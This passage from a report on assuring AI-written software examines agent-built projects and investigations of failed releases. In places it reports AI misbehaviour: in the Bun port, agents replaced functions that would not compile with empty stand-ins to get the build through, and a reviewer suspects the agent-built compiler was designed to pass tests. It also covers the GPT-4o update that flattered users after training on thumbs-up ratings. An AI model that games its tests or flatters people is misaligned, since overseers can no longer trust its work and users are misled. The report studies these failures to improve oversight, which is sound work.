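Managerial independence matters because a builder that can restart its verifier can keep doing so until it gets an approval. A verifier would lack incentive independence if a company rewarded it when the pipeline passed, because it would then benefit from weak tests. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments described here don't show how much either kind of independence would help.

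Ghanem argues that meeting all three requirements does not guarantee independent errors. Two companies can license the same model, and models from different providers may have been trained on much of the same public code. He therefore wants people to measure independence for each pair of builder and verifier. Fuzzers and proof checkers do not share a language model's tendencies, but each detects only the kinds of error it was designed to find.

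A verifier has to be good at finding faults as well as independent, as GPT-5.5's result illustrates. One that picked its test inputs and expected answers at random would be useless, even though it would be independent of any builder.

### Whether to accept the builder's tests as release evidence

Sion and April recommend using the builder's tests for development and never counting them alone as evidence for release. This is a sensible rule for consequential systems, but their experiment does not establish it, because every program that passed the builder's tests was correct. SpecBench provides stronger support, since passing the visible tests was often weak evidence that a large program was correct.

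I would count a builder's test as evidence for the case it checks, if someone has confirmed the expected answer. Such tests may be enough for a small internal tool with a precise specification, where mistakes are easy to reverse. In a payment service, a missing retry test matters even if the current code is correct, because a later change could charge customers twice and still pass the existing tests.

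A separate verifier is therefore probably worth its cost for the payment company, but a person should examine its objections before they block a release. The experiment also gives reason to check the harness, for example by running new tests on a program already known to be correct.

A verifier given a specification that was wrong about the bank would still miss the yen error, but it might report a useful question. When verifiers worked from the specification alone, they reported at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. They also missed some obvious ones. For example, none reported the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which Sion and April had used as an example of an open question.

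## Field reports: software built by AI agents and checked largely by tests

Sion and April's services were small enough for one person to read all the code. In 2026 people also used coding agents to build much larger systems, and some of them published accounts of the work. These accounts lack the controls of an experiment, but they cover what people decided once the tests passed and what went wrong afterwards.

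### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked on ImpossibleBench, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust.

No person or program directed the agents. Each one ran in a loop:

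1. The agent started with no memory of earlier sessions and read the notes they had left.
2. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would take the same one.
3. It did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and released the claim.
4. The loop started a new session.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding set-up, because an agent will solve whatever problem the tests define. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake. A quick mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample each time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents to cover more of the suite. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added a CI pipeline with stricter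 rules to block such changes.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, needed a different method. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so the agents could each work on a different failure. Compiling the kernel is a single task, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler whose output he could trust:

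1. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. GCC helped them locate faults, but the test was still whether the kernel worked. It would not have caught wrong code in a part of the kernel that the trial never used.

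The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, several databases and the game Doom. Carlini also lists what it could not do:

- On ordinary PC processors, it relies on GCC for a small piece of code that starts the kernel. Its own version came to over 60 KB, and Linux allows 32 KB.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
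- With every optimisation switched on, its programs are less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off.
- It fails to build some projects, and Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler.

He tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. He warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", which is rarely true. He once worked as a penetration tester, finding security holes in companies' products, and he worries that programmers might deploy software they have never checked themselves.

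Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, read the published code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls it a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thinks several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. He thinks its public bug list seems to confirm this. Such errors are especially serious in a compiler, because one wrong translation can silently damage other people's programs.

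The agents had worked against these test suites for much of the project, so the 99% resembles SpecBench's scores on visible tests, which were often much higher than its scores on hidden tests. Lattner's review is the closest thing here to a hidden test, although it doesn't include a score.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Memory-release mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another programming language, rejects a large share of these mistakes.

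In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time ported 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Unlike Carlini's agents, which started from nothing, Sumner's had a working program to copy. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both the original and the port. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Most importantly, it existed before the port, so the agents had not designed it around their own code.

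For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they took shortcuts, replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and this stopped within a few hours.

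Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May a run passed on all six platforms. Sumner's chart shows failures on at least five of those platforms in each of the previous four runs, though some of these failures may have come from tests that fail at random.

According to Bun's account of the merge, Sumner then confirmed that the tests were really running, tried various commands by hand and merged the code himself. He had read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig, but does not claim to have read all of it. He kept the merge separate from the release. He was then confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not to give it to users as a finished version.

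Bun's developers say that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch press report from May, objected that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims can be true, and a test may need to change because the program has improved. One old test expected an error when Bun read a settings file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version needed less memory for this and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Someone would have to review the changed tests one by one to know whether the critics' objection is justified.

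### How the port reached users, and what broke

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, nine weeks before Bun's stable release. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this in July when he found Bun 1.4.0 in his own installation, while the newest public release was still 1.3.14. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Other users could opt in to a preview version.

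The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Many users were unhappy about the wait. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates and over 5,000 changes still awaiting a decision. By early July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It had also run fuzzers on Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

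By then the Bun team had found 19 regressions (faults introduced by the port) and fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

- Zig runs the code inside an assertion, a built-in check, in every build. The Rust equivalent disappears from release builds, and it took with it a step that Bun needed for updating web pages during development. Debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults, still worked.
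- An agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.

The port had passed more than a million checks despite these faults. A code comment marked the 64 as a placeholder, so a careful reader could have caught the problem, but the test suite evidently had no project large enough to reveal it.

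More faults appeared after the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, lists 202 fixed issues and labels at least 12 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. The notes do not specify how many of the regressions came from the port. Version 1.4 also had many new features (*Bun 1.4*, 2026), any of which could have caused a regression.

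On 10 October, Sumner (2026) reported another 166 fixed issues in *Bun v1.4.3*. Such totals can't measure the port's quality because they also include faults that predate it.

The old version, written in Zig, also had serious problems. In one trial, Bun packaged the same project 2,000 times in a single process. By the end, the Zig version was using 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version 0.6 GB. In July the team also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version had fixed. Deciding whether to release a new version requires comparing it with what people would otherwise use. On these figures the release looks reasonable, even though the tests had missed a good deal.

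### 828 passing tests and an idle agent

Unlike a port, a new feature doesn't start with parts that already work together. This difference mattered for a developer who calls himself Raph, who runs SAM, an open-source platform for coding agents. SAM's new feature was supposed to take a written task, set up a cloud machine and have an agent do the work. AI agents built it in eight separate changes, each with its own tests and an automated review.

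In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes the first real trial of a feature meant to work without anyone watching. The platform set up the machine, created a workspace and marked the task as in progress. When he opened the workspace about half an hour later, Claude Code was waiting for its first message. A function whose name suggested that it created an agent session only recorded that a session existed. Claude Code itself started when somebody opened the workspace in a browser.

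Each of the eight changes relied on another part to deliver the task to the agent, and none delivered it. The specification didn't describe how to deliver the task, and it wrongly assumed that the existing system could already start an agent properly. The repair took about 629 lines, and Raph now requires at least one test of the complete path for every feature.

The 828 tests in Raph's title covered only the part of SAM that users see, so the number is a little misleading. The missing step was elsewhere. Other parts had tests too, but none followed a task all the way to an agent. Raph argues that AI agents make this kind of failure more likely because they build what the specification describes without questioning its gaps. That is plausible, but his story doesn't establish it, since human teams also forget to connect things.

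### A healthcare platform and its faulty monitors

Raph found the fault by trying the feature, which doesn't require reading any code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) examine the limits of this approach. They studied an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform that handles scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helps staff take notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

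The operator approved the plan for each feature before the agents built it. The project's tests then ran, a separate agent reviewed the change, and she tried it in a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data. She told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the failure it was meant to detect recreated and confirmed that the test failed.

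This worked well for anything she could see on a screen. But she could not see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, so she depended on other software to tell her. That software failed in four ways:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. A backup job can finish on time and still leave a file that nobody can restore.
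- An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. If an audit reports only the problems it finds, its silence looks the same whether everything is fine or it never ran.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. Suppose 100 checks should run, 80 return a result and 78 of those pass. The report would show 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks had passed.
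- A monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the service. Ferris and Bonilla consider this the most consequential of the incidents.

The first three failures made the system look healthier than the evidence justified. Simple measures would help against them, such as restoring a backup on a spare machine and keeping a list of the checks that should have run. The fourth was a false alarm, and it did damage because the monitor could act on its results without the operator's approval. If the monitor had been limited to notifying her, she would have lost a few minutes.

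Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with three public lists of common security weaknesses and the security rules of US health-privacy law. Nobody had consulted these sources while building up the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). This suggests that the operator's method had led her to many recognised concerns.

As they point out, the figure does not establish that the platform is secure. It counts the concerns that some check addresses, but a check can address a concern and still miss the fault, as the backup monitors did. Fifteen items had no check, and an attacker may need only one opening. The lists are also public, so the agents may have learned them in training. A good match would then provide little information about dangers the lists leave out.

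The operator had the authority to decide what went live, but it is less clear how well she could understand the basis for decisions about backups or security, because she had to rely on reports from software that was sometimes wrong. Her reviewing agents may not have helped much, since they used the same family of models as the builder and could miss the same problems.

### What each project had to check against

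| Project | Existing specification | Trusted oracle | Who decided on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | An established language with ready-made test suites | The test suites, with GCC to help locate faults in the kernel build | Carlini published it as an experiment and did not propose it for production |
| Bun | The behaviour of the Zig version | A large test suite that existed before the port | Sumner merged it and held back the release |
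| SAM | A written specification that left out a necessary step | Tests of separate parts, but none of the whole | Raph oversaw the changes, which the project merged before the first full trial |
| Healthcare platform | The operator's own descriptions | Her judgement for visible features, and fallible monitors for the rest | The operator approved every change |

The tests were most useful where the right answer already existed. If the payment company moved its refund service to another language, it would have an old version to compare against, as Bun did. It could replay last month's refunds through both versions and investigate every difference. Yen refunds are more like the healthcare platform, because no earlier version handled them and somebody has to find out what the bank expects. The old version can also be wrong. Bun's agents copied a counting error from the Zig code, and the error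 could occur only after the temporary value of 64 lowered the limit on file names.

Four cases can't show that the specification or the oracle made the difference, because the projects also differed in their models, budgets and people. Carlini and Sumner are experts, and both work for the company that sells the model they used. Raph's post promotes his platform, and he says he wrote it largely with an agent. Ferris and Bonilla checked the interviews against the records where they could, but caution that the operator helped create the process she described, which may have made the account too favourable. People are also more likely to write about a project that went unusually well or badly, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail.

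The number of known faults also depends on how many people use the software. Bun has a huge number of users, who can run into an unusual fault within days and report it. A platform for one healthcare practice has far fewer, and a useless backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

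## Investigations: four releases that were cleared and then failed

Carlini, Sumner and the other developers chose to write about their projects. An organisation usually has less choice after a serious public failure, because regulators, partners or customers want to know why it approved the release. Investigations of such failures concentrate on what people checked, what they left out and who approved the deployment. The four investigations in this section concern a security update, a spacecraft, a bank's new computer platform and a chatbot, all of which had passed many checks before release.

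### CrowdStrike and the 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a program called the sensor, which runs on each customer's computer and watches for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules to keep up with attackers. On 19 July 2024, one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed Windows computers around the world.

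In CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published 18 days later, the company traced the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024 it released a sensor that could apply a new type of rule, aimed at attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
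2. A rule gives a pattern for each field. Every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look at the missing input.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one of them required something specific in the 21st field.
4. The next time Windows reported a relevant event, the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever lay in memory after the end of the list and treated it as an address, which was invalid.
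5. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault like this stops the whole computer and not just one program.

Several checks came close to this fault but missed it. Before the February release, CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases chosen to represent expected use. These tests used manually created rules, each with a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test used a rule designed to match any value, so it did not need the 21st input either. Each version of the sensor also goes through Microsoft's certification programme, but only with the rule files that exist at the time, so certification cannot cover a rule written months later.

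The last check was the Content Validator, a program that examines each rule file before release. It compared the new rules with the written definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed the rules. Like the yen test, the validator relied on the same false assumption as what it was checking, in this case an assumption about CrowdStrike's own sensor.

In a preliminary review quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike said it released the rules because of the tests it had run before first using this type of rule in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier rules. CrowdStrike didn't name anyone who made the decision in that passage. All the earlier successes came from rules with a wildcard in the 21st field, so even a thousand more would not have shown whether a rule without one would work.

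CrowdStrike also did not release the file in stages, starting with a few machines and continuing only if they kept working. A staged release would still have contained the fault, but the first machines would probably have revealed it quickly, because the crash came at the next relevant event. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number before the update.

Most of the repairs were simple. On 25 July CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and from 27 July its build tools compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied. It wrote tests that put a specific pattern in every field, and it now tests each new rule individually. CrowdStrike releases new rules to one group of machines at a time, with a wait between groups, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. CrowdStrike's *Remediation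 and Guidance Hub* lists this staged release process as complete. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

Comparing 20 with 21 takes almost no effort, but nobody had automated the check, perhaps partly because CrowdStrike classed its rule files as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike put new sensors through functional tests, fuzzing and fault injection, but relied much more heavily on the validator for new rules, even though a bad rule could crash a computer just as a bad sensor could.

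### Starliner's clock

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. In December 2019 NASA and Boeing cleared it for its first orbital flight, an uncrewed test that was part of certifying it to carry people.

A capsule like this separates from its rocket before reaching a stable orbit and has to fire its own engines at the right moment to get there. Starliner timed this burn with a mission clock, which it set by copying the time from the rocket. It copied the time hours too early, so the clock was badly wrong. As a result, the guidance software could not time the burn correctly, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Starliner landed safely but never reached its planned orbit or docked with the station.

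Boeing had tested the software in segments, with a break at the point where the capsule leaves the rocket. The clock error arose before that point and did its damage after it. A test of the launch can pass with the wrong time in the capsule's memory, because nothing has used that time yet. A test of the next segment has to start from a state that the testers set up, and if they give the capsule the right time, the burn happens on schedule and that test passes too. SAM's eight changes failed in much the same way, because each part relied on something that no other part carried out.

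Investigators also found a second coding error, which affected the burn for disposing of the service module, the section the capsule sheds before returning to Earth. According to a NASA statement reposted by SpaceRef, there were 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. The final total was 80 recommendations because the review also covered a communications problem (AVweb, *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*).

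NASA grouped the early actions under four headings. Boeing would correct the code, strengthen its reviews, improve its tests and recheck the software whenever the hardware design changed. The tests would run end to end, on simulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". A complete run can expose a mistake at a handover, but faulty software can still pass if the simulated rocket reports the time differently from the real one. The final review went further, recommending end-to-end tests with as much real flight hardware as possible before each flight, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*.

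John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said the company would now test the software from start to finish, according to WKMG's *Testing opportunities missed ahead of ill-fated Boeing Starliner spaceflight, review finds*. Boeing also agreed to repeat the flight at no cost to taxpayers.

The decision to fly Starliner without a crew looks better than the testing. NASA and Boeing had claimed only that the spacecraft was ready for a flight to help find out whether it could carry astronauts, and this limited the harm when the clock failed.

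NASA planned for Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, to last 8 to 14 days, but after faults in the propulsion system it extended the mission to 93 days and brought the capsule back without its crew. A new investigation covered organisation and culture as well as engineering. Because the faults were in the propulsion system, they are little evidence of whether the earlier software repairs worked. But the spacecraft was still not ready in every other respect after the list of 80 repairs was finished.

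### TSB's second data centre

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform. SABIS, a group of Sabadell subsidiaries, would build and run the platform. Over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, TSB moved most of its operations at once, with no practical way to reverse the move.

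Three investigations examined what went wrong. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote a review for TSB's board, which TSB (2019) published along with the points it disputed. Britain's two banking regulators published their findings in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

The new platform ran in two data centres that were meant to share the work at all times, so that key services would continue if one centre failed. TSB planned to test both centres together under heavy load, but around the end of February 2018 it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The platform already supported some live services, and SABIS wanted to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*.

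This was a legitimate worry, but the Financial Conduct Authority found that TSB had weighed only the risk of running the test, not the risk of leaving it out. TSB's IT staff saw the choice as purely technical. They made it outside the committee responsible for such decisions, kept no record of it and told nobody more senior.

TSB had also gone without full design documents for the new infrastructure, so it had no good way to check on paper that the two centres matched the design. The regulators point out that this made testing more important. A few weeks before the move, the bank gave up part of that testing as well.

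SABIS was supposed to make the centres identical, but some of their settings differed. After the move, many customer sessions in the app and on the website failed. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks a test of both centres would probably have found the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority concludes, a little more cautiously, that TSB missed an opportunity to find some of the errors.

### What TSB's board heard

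On 18 April, four days before the move was complete, the board considered a 972-page memo containing a recommendation to proceed, statements of readiness from the heads of each part of the bank, and opinions from the risk and audit teams. The final report on load testing and similar checks had arrived only the previous afternoon. It mentioned that the tests of the app and website had used one data centre but did not identify this as a risk. The board then handed authority to a sub-committee, which let a team of executives start and finish the move.

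The board also needed to know whether SABIS could run the platform. SABIS depended on 85 suppliers and considered four of them critical. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), on TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, shows how an assurance about readiness travelled upwards:

1. The critical suppliers sent SABIS statements about their readiness.
2. On 5 April SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident. It referred to the suppliers' statements, some of which it had yet to receive, and noted that some of its own tests were unfinished.
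3. In a single paragraph of the memo, Abarca told the board that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter. The board's papers did not include the letter.

All but one of these letters and statements listed unfinished tasks or tests. The regulators describe them as partly "statements of good intention" rather than statements of completed work. SABIS finished its outstanding tests on 17 April, but TSB never asked for an updated letter. The assurance that reached the board no longer included the qualifications.

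Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. Under British rules that hold named senior managers accountable, he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The authority found that he relied too heavily on the letter and failed to have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed after problems with the first services on the new platform. But he had played a major part in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017, so he was evidently able to say that the bank was not ready.

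The board seems to have lacked other information too. Slaughter and May found that the system had more than 2,000 defects relating to testing when it went live, but the board had heard of only about 800, according to QA Financial. Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that, if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" by testing only one data centre, and that the decision "was kept from me" (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019).

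The board could still have asked harder questions. TSB later acknowledged that it had set the original date on "very little information". When the project fell behind, the bank announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before the board approved the plan for meeting it. The project then fell behind that plan too, and types of testing that should have run in sequence ran at the same time. Slaughter and May concluded that the board had lacked "common sense" (Williams, 2019, *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*). The firm also criticised the board for taking no independent advice on the project as a whole, according to Computer Weekly.

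### The failure, the penalties and TSB's reply

TSB moved every account balance correctly, "to the penny" in the bank's words. But up to 1.9 million customers could not use online banking, some for weeks (BBC News, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). Many phoned instead and overloaded the call centres, and others queued in branches that also had computer faults. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid about £32.7 million in redress.

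In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Abarca was fined £81,620 in April 2023. All three fines include a 30% discount for settling. By then TSB had replaced its leadership, taken direct control of its IT operations and changed how it handled outages and critical suppliers.

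TSB's board disputed parts of the Slaughter and May review. TSB said the decision rested on a great deal of evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. External experts had judged the governance suitable for a project of this size. The bank said nothing the board saw suggested that customers would suffer such disruption.

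That may well be true, but it is a better defence against a charge of recklessness than against one of insufficient scrutiny. The pilot group was about 0.03% of the customer base, so it could reveal broken features but not how the platform would perform with everyone else using it. The regulators also saw the early transfers differently, because some had caused outages or breached service agreements, and TSB had accepted these problems as expected dips that would pass as the platform matured.

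IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, reported that it had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB replied that IBM's findings were early hypotheses after only three days' work, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. That objection was fair, but the regulators reached a similar view of the testing after spending more than four years on their own report.

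### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, some of them for advice on personal problems. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

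OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative account of the cause. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, this new signal seems to have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

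Unlike Boeing's segments, the changes did go through checks in combination. OpenAI assessed the finished model in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations** used fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide.
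- **A trial with a small share of users** compared the new version with the old by ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. This was an evaluation gap, because the checks accepted a model that broke a written requirement.

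The user trial was also a weaker check than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers had improved. OpenAI accepts that the trial lacked the right signals to detect the problem, though it doesn't explicitly link this to the training.

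The company launched the model despite the testers' vague doubts because of the positive signals from users, and it has since called this "the wrong call". The testers were at a disadvantage because they could not name the fault they sensed, while everyone else had good results to cite. OpenAI's process also gave them little formal power, since it had used even its measurements of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches.

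OpenAI responded by promising to change its launch process. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

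Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement thin, but compared this fuller one to a good report on a service outage. The promises are specific enough to be useful. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, though they can't easily check how much a tester's doubt counts in a launch meeting. Like CrowdStrike, OpenAI didn't identify any individual who made the decision, writing only that "we decided to launch".

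### Comparing the four decisions

| Release | Main evidence in its favour | What the checks left out | Who cleared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's rule file | Earlier tests, earlier rules and the validator | A specific pattern in the 21st field | The company, with no named decision-maker |
| Starliner's first orbital flight | Tests of separate mission segments | The path from setting the clock to the engine burn | NASA and Boeing, for a flight without a crew |
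| TSB's move to a new platform | Rehearsals, a pilot, tests of one data centre and written assurances | Both data centres under load | The board and its sub-committee, on the advice of executives |
| The GPT-4o update | Offline and safety evaluations and a user trial | Sycophancy | OpenAI, with no named decision-maker |

None of these failures came mainly from a requirement gap. CrowdStrike's definition listed the 21st field, Starliner's mission plan included the burn, TSB's specification called for identical data centres, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Either the tests were at fault or the test conditions differed from real ones. This doesn't refute the argument by Krentsel and colleagues that nobody can certify a set of requirements as complete. Investigators recognise a broken rule more easily than a missing one, so their reports may understate how common requirement gaps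 are.

The cases differ more in what people knew. As far as CrowdStrike's account shows, nobody had noticed the mismatch before the crash, so asking staff to report their concerns would not have helped. At TSB, some IT staff knew about the missing test, and a rule requiring them to tell the board might have changed the decision. OpenAI's decision-makers had heard the doubt and overruled it. They needed a better way to weigh it, such as a short delay while someone investigated what felt off.

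The harm depended heavily on how the organisations released the systems. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day. NASA and Boeing had kept astronauts off the flight. CrowdStrike had no staged rollout, and TSB had chosen a migration it could not reverse. For the payment company, a limit on refunds and a working copy of the old version might do more to limit harm than another thousand tests.

### Hindsight and selection bias

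Investigators study only releases that failed, so their reports are a biased sample of all releases. Suppose an industry makes 10,000 releases in a year, and 8,000 of them skip a full test under realistic conditions. If one release in 1,000 fails whether or not it had the test, eight of the failures will be releases that skipped the test and two will be releases that ran it. Eight of the ten investigations will find a missing test, and readers will probably conclude that skipping the test is dangerous, although in this example skipping it made no difference.

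Now suppose that only 5,000 releases skipped the test and the numbers of failures stay the same. The failure rate is then 0.16% without the test and 0.04% with it, so releases that skipped the test failed four times as often. The ten reports would be the same in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, we would need to know how many releases skipped the test and went well, and none of these investigations provides that number.

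The reports do mention some successes. CrowdStrike had sent out several rules of the same type without trouble, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. These numbers are too small to give a useful failure rate, and the successes may have been due to luck rather than good checks. People rarely investigate why a release went well. CrowdStrike's early rules ran on a sensor with the same hidden fault, and the company discovered this only because a later rule triggered it.

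Selection bias matters less when explaining a single failure. In CrowdStrike's case, the chain from the missing input to the crash is mechanical, and a test with a specific pattern in the 21st field would very probably have exposed the fault. TSB would plausibly have found its faults by testing both data centres, but this is less certain because testers would still have had to notice and understand them. It is even harder to know what OpenAI would have found if it had waited another week.

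Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, affects how we judge people as well as causes. The testers' unease about GPT-4o now looks like a clear warning. Whether OpenAI should have acted on it depends partly on how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If they had doubts about six of 20 updates and only one of the six was bad, a rule that blocked all six would have held back five good ones. That might still be worthwhile, but the decision is harder than it looks in hindsight.

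TSB's directors similarly defend themselves by pointing to what they knew in April 2018. Later investigators knew which sentence in the test report mattered, whereas the directors had 972 other pages in front of them. But the regulators could have faulted some of TSB's conduct even if the move had gone perfectly, because the bank had planned to test both data centres, then dropped the test informally and without a record.

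The report writers' interests also matter. CrowdStrike and OpenAI investigated themselves. TSB commissioned the Slaughter and May review but says it had no editorial control. TSB and Abarca settled with the regulators, so no tribunal tested the regulators' findings.

The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to document technical decisions like TSB's so that people can later revisit the reasons. If the payment company did this for every release, including those that went well, it could eventually compare the releases where it skipped a check with the rest. It could also count how often a colleague's doubt was justified.

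## Reviews of assurance cases: what a reasoned judgement contains and where it fails

TSB's staff kept no record of why they tested only one data centre, so nobody above them could question the reasons before the move. An assurance case puts the reasons for a decision in writing while people can still object to them. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their most capable models.

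### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case must fit a particular use. The definition that Bloomfield (2026) quotes in *Understanding* requires a system to be dependable enough "for a given application in a given environment". Evidence that is enough for a trial with one shop may therefore be far too little for a thousand shops.

| Part | What it is | Example from the payment service |
|---|---|---|
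| Claim | A statement that the case tries to establish | Wrong yen refunds will cost the company at most 500,000 yen |
| Context | The version, users and conditions that the claim covers | Version 4.2, one shop in Japan, until the end of the month |
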